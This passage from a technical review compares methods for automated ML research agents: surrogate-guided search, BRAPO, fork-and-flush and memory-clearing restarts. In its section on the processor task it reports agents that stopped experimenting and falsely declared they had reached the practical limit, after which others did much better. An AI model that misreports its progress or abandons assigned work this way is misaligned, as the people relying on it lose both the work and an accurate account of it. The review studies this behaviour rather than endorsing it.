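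### How well language models predict experiments

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this premise directly. Three LLMs proposed and implemented 288 changes to solutions for eight past Kaggle competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Of these, 269 were usable. Five LLMs then predicted the new score from the code, its current score and the exact change.

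| Model | R² | Direction right | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

R² is the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, and a perfect predictor scores 1. Under a simple Gaussian model, the idea that Opus ranks highest improves on the average idea by about 70% as much as the truly best idea does. Opus's ranking is a useful estimate of value, and it was made without any past experiments on the task. The models also didn't favour their own ideas.

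Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that every model underestimates large changes, but any imperfect forecaster will do that, since part of every large change is unpredictable. Someone choosing an experiment needs to know how big the real gain is, on average, for a given predicted gain. The last column gives this slope, calculated by dividing R² by the slope in the fourth column. When Opus predicts a gain of 1, the real gain averages about 0.8. By this measure the predictions are too large, although shrinking them all by a fixed factor would remove most of that error.

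The test was probably easier than autoresearch. The starting solutions ranked near the middle, and asking for bad ideas as well as good ones widened the range of outcomes. Karpathy's agent kept about 20 of 700 edits, and it is harder to tell edits apart when they all score close to the current best. Accuracy also varied a lot by task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another, and a researcher starting a new project wouldn't know which to expect.

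Nobody asked these models how uncertain they were, but an acquisition function needs that estimate too. In *SciPredict* (2026), LLMs predicted the results of natural-science experiments with 14% to 26% accuracy, about level with human experts at 20%, but their confidence was a very poor guide to when they were right. Brunzema and colleagues cite similar findings as a reason to give their agent, Sara, a separate surrogate. The claim that LLMs' stated uncertainty is unreliable is therefore better supported than the claim that they cannot value their own ideas, which is too strong, at least for the best current models.

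### How a Large Discovery Model chooses a run

Yu and colleagues leave the proposing to the LLM and give the valuing to a Gaussian process. On autoresearch their system, the Large Discovery Model, works like this:

```
the LLM names adjustable features of train.py (learning rate, width, depth, ...)
repeat until the budget runs out:
    fit a Gaussian process to past runs, described by those features
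    the LLM proposes a pool of candidates, having read the history
    compute the expected improvement of each candidate
    run the candidate with the highest value, and record its score
    if progress has stalled: the LLM reviews the history
                             and adds or reshapes features
```

The Gaussian process takes each program as a list of numbers, one for each feature. Scoring a candidate takes little computation compared with training a model, so the system can score many candidates for each one it runs. In one set of tests, the LLM proposed either four candidates per round with four variants of each, or eight with eight variants of each, so the surrogate scored 16 or 64 variants for every five-minute run.

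Behind this procedure is a general formula for how the surrogate should change the LLM's choices:

```
π(x) = p(x) · exp(η · a(x)) / Z
```

Here p(x) is the probability that the LLM proposes program x, given all its input so far, and a(x) is the acquisition value of x. The weight η sets how much the acquisition value counts, and Z rescales the results so they add up to 1. The system draws its next experiment from π.

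The formula balances a high average acquisition value against staying close to programs the LLM is likely to generate. Yu and colleagues look for the distribution q that maximises the average of a(x) under q, minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, a standard measure of how far q has moved from p. This quantity equals (log Z)/η minus 1/η times the divergence between q and π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at q = π.

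Setting η to zero makes every exponential equal to 1, so Z is also 1 and π(x) = p(x). The system then runs whatever the LLM would have proposed, which is the plain loop. Any weighing of ideas that the agent does in words is already part of p. As η grows without limit, the system runs the candidate with the highest acquisition value, as it does on autoresearch.

The two candidates from the earlier worked example show what happens in between. Expected improvement was 0.00050 for the safe adjustment A and 0.00076 for the riskier B. Suppose the LLM proposes A four times as often as B:

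| η | Chance of running A | Chance of running B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 24% |
| 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 77% |
| 20,000 | 2% | 98% |

The values of η look enormous only because differences in val_bpb are tiny. A sensible setting depends entirely on the units of the score.

Nobody can compute p(x) for every possible program, so the system samples a pool of programs from the LLM and chooses among them with probabilities proportional to exp(η · a(x)). The choice still depends on p because programs the LLM favours appear in the pool more often.

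Yu and colleagues varied η only in tasks outside machine learning. In a search for molecules to bind a cancer protein, KRAS G12D, they tried settings including η = 0, and higher values generally gave better results after 80 evaluations. In a search for antibody sequences, the results for all settings from η = 0 to η = ∞ were too close to separate. They attribute this to the LLM's weak knowledge of antibodies and to the use of a version of the system in which the LLM already concentrates the candidates around good earlier ones. They report that, on autoresearch, the full system beat loops without a surrogate.

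### Exploitation, exploration and discovery

Bayesian optimization traditionally balances exploitation and exploration. Exploitation runs candidates that the surrogate predicts with high confidence will do well, while exploration runs candidates with uncertain predictions to learn more. Yu and colleagues add a third activity, discovery, which changes the set of candidates that the search can reach or the surrogate can represent.

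Suppose the features are learning rate, width and depth. Trying a learning rate close to the best one so far is exploitation. Trying a depth far from any tested value is exploration, because the surrogate can make a prediction for it, but a very uncertain one. If the LLM writes a lookup table that stores short word sequences and adds the table's size as a feature, that is discovery. A program doesn't count as a discovery just because nobody has run it.

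The distinction explains why a surrogate over a fixed list of settings can run out of useful suggestions while good ideas remain. It also shows a limit of the proposed remedy, because the surrogate has no coordinate for the table size until the LLM adds it. Before then, the surrogate has no meaningful mean or uncertainty for any program that contains the table, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge in their definitions. The acquisition function therefore cannot guide the choice of which new mechanism to invent. The LLM makes that choice in words, as it does in the plain loop, and the surrogate helps mainly with tuning the mechanism afterwards.

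Their results suggest that this unscored step matters a lot. On autoresearch, progress slowed after early gains and picked up again once the LLM revised the features. When they kept the feature list fixed from the start, the search levelled off at a worse score.

### What the regret analysis separates and assumes

Regret is how much worse an experiment turned out than the best possible program would have. Yu and colleagues split it in two:

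```
regret in round t  =  (best possible − best reachable)  +  (best reachable − the one run)
```

The first part, the discovery gap, is due to the limits on which programs the LLM could have proposed. The second is due to the choice among those programs. If the best possible val_bpb were 0.92, the best the LLM could have reached were 0.95, and the actual result were 0.97, the discovery gap would be 0.03 and the loss from choosing would be 0.02.

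Their theorem puts a ceiling on the average regret over T rounds. With high probability it is at most the sum of three terms:

```
discovery gap:        average over rounds of  L · r^χ
learning the scores:  2 √(C β γ / T)
sampling shortfall:   average over rounds of  ζ + (1/η) · log(1 / (ρ κ))
```

In the first term, r is the distance from the best possible program to the nearest reachable one, and L and χ describe how quickly scores worsen with distance. In the second term, β sets the width of the surrogate's error bars, γ is the most information T experiments could give about the scores, and C is a constant that depends on the noise. The second term shrinks as T grows if βγ grows more slowly than T.

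The third term accounts for drawing from π instead of always running the top candidate. κ is the probability that the LLM proposes something whose acquisition value is within ζ of the best reachable one, and ρ is an allowed chance of failure. A better-informed LLM raises κ, but the term depends on κ only through its logarithm, so a tenfold increase in κ lowers the term by just 2.3/η.

The proof uses the upper confidence bound as its acquisition function, which is the predicted reward plus √β times the uncertainty. Suppose every reachable program's true reward differs from its predicted reward by at most √β times its uncertainty. Then no reachable program's true reward exceeds the highest upper bound, and the program the system runs has an upper bound close to the highest. The true reward of that program is at most 2√β times its uncertainty below its upper bound. Adding up these uncertainties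 over all rounds gives the second term.

The theorem assumes that the surrogate is calibrated, which is what the system is meant to achieve, and gives no reason to think it is. The usual mathematical conditions for calibration also require the score to be a smooth function of the features, so two programs with the same feature values must have the same expected score. A coding agent can break this condition by changing a line of code that no feature describes.

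The theorem doesn't count against the plain loop either. Its third term goes to infinity as η approaches zero, and an infinite upper bound rules nothing out. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the discovery gap shrinks, which happens only if the LLM comes up with better ideas.

### BRAPO: testing explanations before the expensive run

A second way to estimate value is to have the LLM make the predictions itself and commit to them. *BRAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that current searches learn which programs do well but never test explanations of why. It makes the same objection to surrogates, which predict a score without testing any explanation.

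In BRAPO, several LLM agents act as researchers. Each writes a hypothesis about what limits the current best program, without seeing the others' work, and proposes ideas that follow from it. Each hypothesis comes with probability forecasts for the score of every idea. An ordinary program, not an LLM, stores the forecasts before any experiment starts, so no agent can adjust them afterwards.

The system then runs some of the ideas as pilots, which are cheaper versions of the real experiment with fewer seeds, less compute or a smaller model. Three criteria fill separate shares of the pilot budget: ideas on which the hypotheses disagree, ideas with a high expected gain, and ideas unlike anything chosen so far. After the pilots, Bayes' rule updates the weight of each hypothesis:

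```
new weight ∝ old weight × probability the hypothesis gave to the observed pilot scores
```

Part of the weight is reserved for explanations that nobody has written down, and this reserve has a very broad forecast. In an invented example, two hypotheses start with 45% each and the reserve with 10%. If the observed result had a probability of 0.6 under the first hypothesis, 0.1 under the second and 0.2 under the reserve, the new weights would be 81%, 13% and 6%. If its probability were only 0.01 under both hypotheses and still 0.2 under the reserve, the reserve's weight would rise to 69%. This would suggest that all the researchers had missed something, which is a real danger because different LLMs tend to make the same mistakes.

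The researchers read the results, revise their hypotheses and write new candidates. Each researcher forecasts every candidate's full score. The system pools the forecasts, weighting each researcher equally, and runs the candidate with the highest expected improvement. The Bayesian weights therefore affect which candidate is run only indirectly, through what the researchers do after reading those weights.

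Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared BRAPO with two evolutionary search systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, which choose what to build on mainly by past scores. They also tested a version of BRAPO that has no hypotheses or pilots but still forecasts candidates before choosing one. Every system used the same small LLM, GLM-5.3-Flash, and could use ten full evaluations in each of three independent runs, including the evaluation of the starting program. The table gives means and standard deviations for two of the four tasks. One is MaxSAT, a logic puzzle in which the program must satisfy as many weighted conditions as it can. The other is training a language model on enwik8, a sample of Wikipedia text.

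| System | MaxSAT (higher is better) | enwik8, bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.617 ± 0.144 | 1.628 ± 0.069 |
| AdaEvolve | 0.617 ± 0.036 | 1.599 ± 0.117 |
| BRAPO without hypotheses or pilots | 0.771 ± 0.033 | 1.606 ± 0.031 |
| BRAPO | 0.815 ± 0.064 | 1.548 ± 0.009 |

BRAPO also came first on the other two tasks, a route-planning contest problem and training a simulated robot to run. On the robot task it scored 93.5, compared with 88.8 without hypotheses and pilots. On every task except the robot one, it needed at most three full evaluations to beat what the evolutionary systems reached in ten.

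With three runs per system, the MaxSAT gain from hypotheses and pilots is about the size of its standard error, so it could be chance. The enwik8 gain is more convincing, at about three standard errors. A bigger problem is that only the full version of BRAPO runs pilots, and these don't count towards the ten evaluations, so it used more compute than the systems it was compared with. No version was tested with pilots but without written hypotheses, so screening ideas with pilots might explain much of the gain.

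The forecasts themselves did improve after the pilots. For 51 full evaluations that built on an idea from the same round's pilots, the later forecast beat the earlier one by 0.65 bits on average (95% interval 0.21 to 1.06), which means it typically gave the actual result about 1.6 times the probability. Part of the improvement may come from the code rather than the pilots, since the earlier forecast was about an idea and the later one was about a finished program.

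### Whether the surrogate is any better calibrated than the LLM

The main objection to Large Discovery Models is that a Gaussian process surrogate always produces an uncertainty estimate, but that estimate may be too large or too small. In a night of autoresearch, the surrogate is fitted to only a few dozen programs, and the LLM whose judgement it is supposed to correct picks the features that describe them.

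If the LLM leaves out an important feature, two quite different programs may look identical to the surrogate, which will then predict the second program's result from the first's with hardly any uncertainty. If the LLM lists too many features, every program looks new. Yu and colleagues use a kernel under which two programs that differ by one typical distance (the kernel's length scale) on each of k features have correlation exp(−k/2), which is 0.61 for one feature, 0.14 for four and 0.02 for eight. At 0.02, an old result barely affects the surrogate's prediction for the new candidate. When this is true of every candidate in a pool, they all get nearly the same expected improvement, and the choice among them is close to arbitrary.

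On autoresearch, Yu and colleagues also keep the kernel's settings fixed, because a few runs are too little data to estimate them well. This is reasonable, but it means the uncertainty depends on where past experiments lie and not on how they turned out. In the one-run formula given earlier, the uncertainty is s√(1 − ρ²), which doesn't contain the score y, and the same is true for any number of runs. After experiments at the same points, a surrogate whose last ten predictions were badly wrong therefore has the same error bars as one whose predictions were all accurate.

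Yu and colleagues concede part of this. They list a badly specified surrogate among the limitations, and say that people still need to adapt kernels and features by hand in each new field. But they mainly argue that the alternative is worse, citing a 2025 study by Gupta, Hartford and Liu which found that LLMs doing Bayesian optimization ignored experimental feedback and performed worse than classical methods. That finding doesn't fully apply to coding agents, since Ning and colleagues' agents found far fewer improvements when they lost access to the log.

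Their ablations address this more directly. On autoresearch, rules that use the uncertainty beat a rule that uses only the predicted mean, which suggests that the uncertainty carries some information. However, they report no repeated runs of this comparison, and a crude bonus for novelty might help as much as a calibrated one. On the molecule task with small candidate pools, a simple average of the two predicted scores did better than the more sophisticated acquisition function.

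Yu and colleagues never report how often real scores fell inside the surrogate's predicted ranges, although their runs contain the data to check. They report one miss, in which the surrogate predicted 0.98147 with very low uncertainty and the run scored 0.98209. They also examined the reasoning their LLM wrote when it could see the surrogate's numbers. Only 1.3% of these texts cited one of the numbers, while 97.2% relied on past results. The surrogate still chose which candidate to run, but it had little visible influence on what the LLM proposed.

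The features can be learned instead of chosen by hand. *How to Guide LLM Generation* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to turn program code into a list of numbers, then trains an ensemble of small networks to predict scores from those numbers. Disagreement within the ensemble is the measure of uncertainty. Before the LLM writes a program, the system predicts how good it will be from the earlier programs it will build on and the kind of change requested. The system ranked first on three of five algorithm-design tasks, with 200 programs per run.

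The evidence that the model's uncertainty estimates help is weak. On the travelling-salesman task, where scores closer to zero are better, the full system averaged −6.351 over three runs. Removing both kinds of uncertainty from the acquisition rule gave −6.464, but removing only one gave −6.899. It is hard to see why removing one would hurt more than removing both, unless chance differences between runs are large. Wang and colleagues leave better calibration to future work.

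Of these three systems, only BRAPO has a published score of its forecasts against actual results. That score compares BRAPO's later forecasts with its earlier ones, so it doesn't show whether a Gaussian process would have predicted the same runs better.

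## The case that accumulated history is what stalls the loop

Yu and colleagues blame the long plateau in their 875-experiment run on the lack of a model of value. Other groups who saw similar plateaus in 2026 blame the run's accumulated history, saying that the agent settles on one approach early and keeps returning to it because of what is already in its record. If they are right, restarting the agent or splitting the run into branches would fix the problem without a surrogate.

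"History" here means the incumbent's code, the other files and results on disk, and the agent's conversation. The proposed remedies differ in which of these they throw away.

### Eight runs of one agent

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research, ran the same agent eight times on one programming puzzle. The agent had to write a program that visits 40 squares of a grid, in a given order, in as few actions as possible. Each run had a language-model budget of about $100 and typically took 80 hours. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. Scores stayed flat at different levels for long stretches, and spending more did little to close the gaps. Since all eight runs had the same model and starting point, the run that ended at 68.3 had not reached the limit of what the agent could do.

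To see what the runs were doing during their plateaus, Cai and colleagues mapped the submitted programs by how similarly they worked. They took up to 51 submissions from each run and had an LLM rewrite each one as a specification that kept the algorithm and every numeric setting but dropped the names and layout of the code. The LLM compared specifications three at a time and ranked the pairs by similarity. Cai and colleagues then used about 6,400 of these judgements per task to place the submissions on a two-dimensional map, so that distances matched the rankings as closely as possible. Submissions from one run mostly stayed in one region of the map, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin.

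Cai and colleagues held out a fifth of the judgements when fitting the map. Across five tasks, the map agreed with 85% of the held-out judgements, where guessing would score 50%. A rule that calls two programs from the same run more alike scored 56%, so the map captures more than which run a program came from. A second fitting method reached 83%. The map therefore reproduces the LLM's judgements, but these tests don't check whether the judgements are right. The same LLM also wrote the specifications and compared them. On a job-scheduling task, the basins overlapped heavily and runs moved freely between them, so Cai and colleagues draw no conclusions about basins for that task.

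### Forking the run and clearing the conversation

Their remedy, fork-and-flush, works on a fixed schedule:

```
start 4 agents from nothing, each with about 6% of the budget
leader = the agent with the highest score
the leader works alone until 33% of the budget is gone
at 33%, and again at 66%:
    copy the leader's files to 4 new agents with empty conversations
    give each of them about 6% of the budget
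    leader = the one with the highest score; discard the other three
    the leader works alone until the next fork or the end of the budget
```

Forking makes the four copies, and flushing empties the conversation but keeps the leader's code and other files. An earlier version forked only when progress stopped, but 15 of 25 runs used up their budget without forking, partly because tiny improvements kept resetting the timer for detecting a stall.

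The schedule's three rounds of trials take about 72% of the budget, and three-quarters of that goes to agents whose work the method discards. This leaves less than half of the total for the line of work that leads to the final program. The schedule therefore helps only if choosing between branches improves the program more than working longer on a single branch would.

Cai and colleagues compared fork-and-flush on 13 tasks with a single long run and with the best of four independent runs that shared the same budget. They rescaled each task so that the worst run scored 0 and the best scored 1. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, against 0.47 for a single run and 0.54 for best-of-four, and it had the highest mean on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a code-breaking task, where single runs solved 155 of 200 cases on average and fork-and-flush solved 145.

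The rescaling makes some small gains look large. On a task of placing relay stations, the mean rose only from 72.59 to 72.81, while on a task of finding the best ordering of 1,000 elements it doubled, from 24.6 to 49.5. Both tasks count equally in the average. Cai and colleagues report a 66% advantage over a single run, but that figure is based on rescaled scores, so it gives little indication of how much a typical program improved.

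Only one of the 13 tasks trains a model. The agent designs a small image classifier for CIFAR, which is scored on accuracy and small size together. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.572, best-of-four 0.560 and a single run 0.429. With four runs and a standard deviation of about 0.1, a lead of 0.012 over best-of-four is far too small to distinguish from chance. Fork-and-flush's lead over a single run is about two standard errors, but best-of-four improved on a single run by nearly as much without carrying any files forward.

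### What the fresh conversation adds

Cai and colleagues also tested each part of the method separately on 11 tasks, leaving out the classifier and another compute-heavy task. In the "flush only" version, a single agent loses its conversation on the same schedule. In the "fork only" version, the agent splits into four branches that all keep the leader's conversation.

| Task | Single run | Flush only | Fork only | Both |
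|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes into a rectangle | 88.56 | 85.91 | 90.74 | 94.41 |
| Adding rectangles on a grid (AHC014) | 23.71 | 23.04 | 24.59 | 57.46 |
| Another contest problem (p150) | 123.47 | 160.80 | 128.57 | 129.74 |
| The 40-square puzzle | 84.26 | 79.73 | 86.68 | 92.79 |
| Code breaking | 155.3 | 148.4 | 147.0 | 144.6 |
| Rescaled average, all 11 tasks | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

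Flush only clears the conversation and changes nothing else, so it is the most direct test of whether the conversation holds the agent back. The average rose from 0.45 to 0.55, but Flush only beat a single run on only six of the 11 tasks and did worse on five. Fork only beat a single run on ten, even though every branch kept its history. When the run was already forking, clearing the conversation as well improved the result on nine tasks.

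A plausible explanation is that a fresh agent is less predictable. It may abandon a good approach or find a better one. With one fresh agent, the run has to accept either outcome, but with four it can keep the best. So the conversation history does seem to matter, but clearing it reliably helps only when something selects among the results.

A fresh conversation often doesn't lead to a new approach. In one run of the packing task, Cai and colleagues measured how far each of the four branches moved on the map after a fork. One moved 43 times the typical distance between submissions and went on to score 93.9, against a median of 84.6 for single runs. The other three also had empty conversations but moved no more than the typical distance. Either the files they inherited kept them there, or the model tends to produce the same approaches even without the earlier conversation. Asking for a different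 approach didn't help branches win either. In each later round, two of the four branches were told to pick one, and they won 46% of 178 rounds, about what chance would give.

### Keeping only the best program

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, go further and remove the files. At the end of each round, their system discards every conversation, every earlier candidate and all the feedback. It keeps only the best program and its score, and new agents start from those. They reason that the best program already contains most of what worked, while the rest is mainly a record of how the agents got there.

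The experiment uses teams of four agents that can read each other's programs. A team forgets three times, so its budget covers four rounds. The baselines are one agent in a single continuous session and four agents that work separately. All three setups used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and had the same budget, $20 or $40 depending on the task. The table gives means over three runs.

| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team that forgets |
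|---|---|---|---|
| AHC014, thousands of points (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Code for a simulated processor, clock cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| The 40-square puzzle (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| autoresearch, val_bpb (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

The largest gain over one agent is 39%, on AHC014, and the largest over separate agents is 15%, on the 40-square puzzle.

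The autoresearch result is the most relevant here. The difference of 0.019 in val_bpb is only 2%, but that is large for this metric. However, the three runs varied a lot. Judging from the published mean, spread and best score, two runs ended near 0.954 and one near 0.975, which is hardly better than the best single agent's 0.977.

Some of the lead also appeared before the team had forgotten anything. Its mean was 0.975 by the end of the first round, better than the other two methods achieved with their full budgets. About 0.005 of the 0.019 lead therefore came from sharing programs or from luck. The mean improved to 0.965 after the first forget and to 0.961 by the end. Nobody ran a team that kept its history for the whole budget on this task, so we don't know how much of that later improvement came from forgetting.

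On AHC014, Tan and colleagues took runs that had stalled and continued each one both with its full history and with only the best program. Over the next 30 proposals per agent, a single agent gained 1.6% with the history and 4.5% without it. Four separate agents gained 1.9% with it and 7.0% without it, and a team gained 1.4% with it and 9.2% without it. Continuing without the history also cost little more than half as much, because the model no longer had to process a long conversation at every turn.

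This is the best evidence that history itself causes a plateau, since both continuations start from the same program with the same score. But it comes from one task, with one stalled state for each set-up and three repeats, and the team's gain after its history was removed varied widely. The experiment also removes the conversation and the old files together, so it can't show which of them caused the plateau.

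### Smaller edits and empty turns

Tan and colleagues also found that agents made smaller edits as a run went on. On AHC014, a typical edit was around 100 lines at first. By the time a single agent had spent four dollars, it was changing only a few lines at a time and reasoning much less before each edit. In the stalled runs, agents starting from the same program made edits of about 40 lines if they had forgotten their history and about six lines if they still had it, so edits did not shrink merely because a better program has less left to fix. The edits by agents that had forgotten their history then shrank again as their new conversations grew.

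On the processor task, much of the plateau came from agents that stopped experimenting. In 532 of 763 turns, a single agent submitted nothing, and these turns accounted for about two-thirds of its spending. In all but one of them, it declared that it could get no further. One agent wrote, "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration", when its program took 1,710 cycles. It later got the program down to 1,644 cycles, and the team that forgot reached 1,077.

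Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, found the same behaviour in CORAL, a system in which several agents share notes. In one run with a billion-token budget, the last improvement came at 231 million tokens. In 98% of the final 1,500 sessions, the agents used no tools. CORAL prompted them to continue and restarted them, but each restart reopened the conversation in which the agent had decided to stop.

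One of the single agents on the processor task stalled for a reason that also fits the second view. It thought of a new way to read values from memory but rejected it after overestimating the resources the method would need. It corrected the estimate on a later turn but still didn't try the idea because it seemed too complex and risky. Tan and colleagues treat this as an effect of a long session, but the agent also misjudged what an experiment was worth, an error that a surrogate is supposed to prevent.

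### SwarmResearch and the two suspected causes

*SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) suggests two reasons why a long-running agent converges on one approach. The agent's conversation fills with small refinements, and the loop keeps only one version of the program, so it discards any different approach that doesn't immediately beat the current version.

Their system changes both. An orchestrating agent, the Shepherd, starts a series of search agents, each with its own branch of the code. Some begin with an empty conversation and look for new approaches, while others inherit the conversation of the agent whose program they are improving. The Shepherd reads summaries of every attempt and decides which program each new agent starts from. It may tell agents what others have already tried, but its instructions forbid it to suggest specific ideas. Without that rule, it usually told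 the agents what to try and eventually concentrated them on the leading approach, so an orchestrator can also converge on one approach.

SwarmResearch beat or roughly matched two rivals, CORAL and EvoX, which evolves both programs and its own search strategy, on 13 of 15 tasks in mathematics, computer systems and programming contests. Each system ran once per task, and no task involved training a model. On the median task, SwarmResearch changed 3.2 times as many lines per attempt as CORAL, which Virk and colleagues take as confirmation that it tried more ambitious ideas. Line counts are only a rough sign of ambition. SwarmResearch also changes both the conversations and the branching, so we can't tell from these results which of the two suspected causes matters.

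Virk and colleagues separately tested how to divide 60 attempts between parallel agents and successive rounds. The best division was 10 to 20 agents working for three to six rounds on four of the five tasks, and five agents working for 12 rounds on the fifth. The most parallel division, 30 agents working for two rounds, was never best. Shorter parallel runs therefore beat longer serial ones, but only up to a point. The test used no fewer than five agents, so it doesn't show how the plain loop's single chain of 60 attempts would compare.

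A case study on making a language model generate text faster did include plain autoresearch. The starting program was 1.68 times as fast as ordinary generation. After about 12 hours, autoresearch had raised this to 1.80, CORAL to 2.26 and SwarmResearch to 4.58. The largest part of SwarmResearch's gain came from processing several texts at once, a standard technique that neither of the other two systems' solutions used. The 23rd search agent introduced it on a fresh copy of the original program, after other agents had already pursued different approaches at length.

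The history view predicts this, but the comparison wasn't quite even. SwarmResearch had spent 11 hours analysing the starting program before its search began. Its faster program also answered only 60.6% of the test questions correctly, while autoresearch's kept the original 65.8%.

### Records that help

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that remember more do better, which suggests that history is not harmful in general. The paper's agent makes one attempt at a time, and each attempt starts from a newly assembled prompt of limited length. The paper tested three ways to fill the space for past attempts. The first kept the latest attempts in full, about six on average. The second kept a short record of every attempt, about 42 on average, and let the agent open any of them in full. The third kept recent attempts and merged the older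 ones into a running summary.

After the first tenth of a run, the agent given short records set a new best score on 12.0% of its attempts, compared with 10.2% for the agent given only recent attempts and 9.7% for the one given a running summary. Short records also gave the best final result with all three language models, both on Kaggle competitions, where the agent's programs train models, and on writing fast GPU code. The result of Ning and colleagues' test without a log was consistent with this.

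These results are compatible with the experiments on forgetting if the trouble comes mainly from long conversations. A short record lists what the agent tried and how it scored. A conversation also contains the reasoning behind every attempt, including any decision to give up. Tam and colleagues didn't test interactive coding agents, whose conversations grow without such a limit, so their results don't count against the claim that long conversations stall the loop.

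In Zhang and colleagues' system, an ordinary program stores every result, and every agent starts each task with an empty conversation. One agent, the Advisor, reads a summary of the results and assigns experiments to workers, which cannot see each other's files or the full history. Compared with EvoX, CORAL and SwarmResearch, the system had the best final result on every task they tried, though most comparisons rest on one run and none involves training a model. On the processor task, removing the workers' isolation made the result only 5 to 11 clock cycles slower over short continuations, but 224 slower over a full run, so a night of autoresearch might be too short for some of these effects to show.

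*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the narrowing directly in loops that do train models. Across four tasks, including a five-minute one modelled on autoresearch, it grouped edits by what the agent was trying to achieve. The number of groups in use fell by 50% to 70% over 500 experiments. By experiment 200 of the five-minute task, 74% of the edits the loop kept changed either the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer settings.

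He and colleagues attribute this to three causes: the model is more familiar with some kinds of edit than others, the acceptance rule favours small and reliable gains, and the agent imitates edits the loop has already kept. A restart removes only the last cause, because the new agent is the same model and is subject to the same acceptance rule. That may be why edits shrink again after every restart.

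Their results also cast doubt on whether narrowing causes the plateau. They made the agent's edits more varied by favouring rare kinds of edit and rejecting near-repeats, and they undid edits whose gains did not carry over to other tests. After 300 experiments on the five-minute task, the loss fell by 0.139, against 0.142 for the plain loop. The gains carried over to other tests much better, but the added variety did not help the score that the loop was optimizing.

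### Whether a branch's score is a value estimate

Fork-and-flush has no surrogate, but it must still choose which of four branches gets the next part of the budget. It chooses based on each branch's score after the trial period. That score is a value estimate if we count the rest of the branch's work as the experiment. Cai and colleagues describe it in much the same way when they compare their method with tree search.

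A branch's score is a crude estimate, with no error bar and no measure of whether the branch is still improving. It is defined as the best score in the branch's whole line of work, including the programs it inherited. A branch halfway through a promising rewrite therefore gets the same score as one that has done nothing. An acquisition function could favour the first branch because its outcome is more uncertain.

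In one of Tan and colleagues' runs, the agents had stalled at 1,201 cycles when a fresh agent tried a much larger change. Its first attempt took 1,409 cycles, and its second only matched the starting point. The agent then borrowed a trick from another agent's program and reached 1,136. If a trial period had ended after the first attempt, selection by score would have discarded the idea.

Scoring a branch also takes far more compute than getting a prediction from a surrogate. Each trial in fork-and-flush uses about 6% of the budget, so the method can compare only four branches at a time and cannot help an agent choose between two edits within a branch. But it measures real programs, so unlike a Gaussian process, it doesn't depend on a well-chosen list of features.

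SwarmResearch lets an orchestrator, the Shepherd, choose which program each agent starts from, and the Shepherd can return to a branch that is behind. In a stripped-down version where the orchestrator could only make this choice, it still beat the best fixed division of attempts on four of five tasks. Choosing well between programs therefore seems to help on its own, though the results may also reflect that the orchestrator was a stronger model than the agents it directed.

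None of these studies compared its method with one guided by a surrogate. Cai and colleagues compared theirs with single runs and best-of-four, Tan and colleagues with one agent and four separate agents, and Virk and colleagues with EvoX, CORAL and fixed divisions of attempts. Their experiments support restarting or branching over continuing one long session, but they don't show that a surrogate would have done worse or added nothing. A surrogate could also be combined with restarting or branching. Its data is kept outside the conversation, so a new agent could keep using its predictions after a restart, but none of these groups tried that.

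## Tuning a fixed list of settings: agents against classical optimizers

Ferreira and colleagues compared agents with classical optimizers on autoresearch and concluded in March 2026 that the classical optimizers were better. Most of their comparison used a fixed search space, where classical optimizers should be strongest.

### Nine methods, 24 hours each

Ferreira and colleagues built the list with a program that scanned `train.py` for constants with names in capital letters. It found 14: five that control the size of the network and its batches, four learning rates, the weight decay, three that shape the learning-rate schedule, and the pattern of attention windows. People then chose a range for each. For example, depth could vary from 4 to 24 layers, compared with 8 in Karpathy's program.

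Every method started from Karpathy's values and had three attempts with different seeds. Each attempt allowed 24 hours of training on one H200 processor, in runs of five minutes. Time that a language model spent thinking did not count toward the 24 hours. A configuration that needed more than 80 gigabytes of memory crashed within 30 seconds and received a val_bpb of 100, so that the optimizers would learn to avoid similar ones.

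Four of the nine methods were classical: TPE, SMAC, CMA-ES and random search. Two were agents modelled on Karpathy's, one that could only choose values for the 14 settings and one that rewrote `train.py`. Another two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as its surrogate. The ninth, Centaur, is a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model, and it had the best average.

Ferreira and colleagues used Qwen3.5, an open-weight language model with 27 billion parameters (27B), and switched off its step-by-step reasoning. They also ran the code-editing agent with a much smaller Qwen model and with two leading commercial models of the time.

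| Method | Best val_bpb, mean of 3 | Standard deviation | Trials | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 317 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 302 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 431 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 336 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 324 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 308 | 3% |
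| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 496 | 48% |
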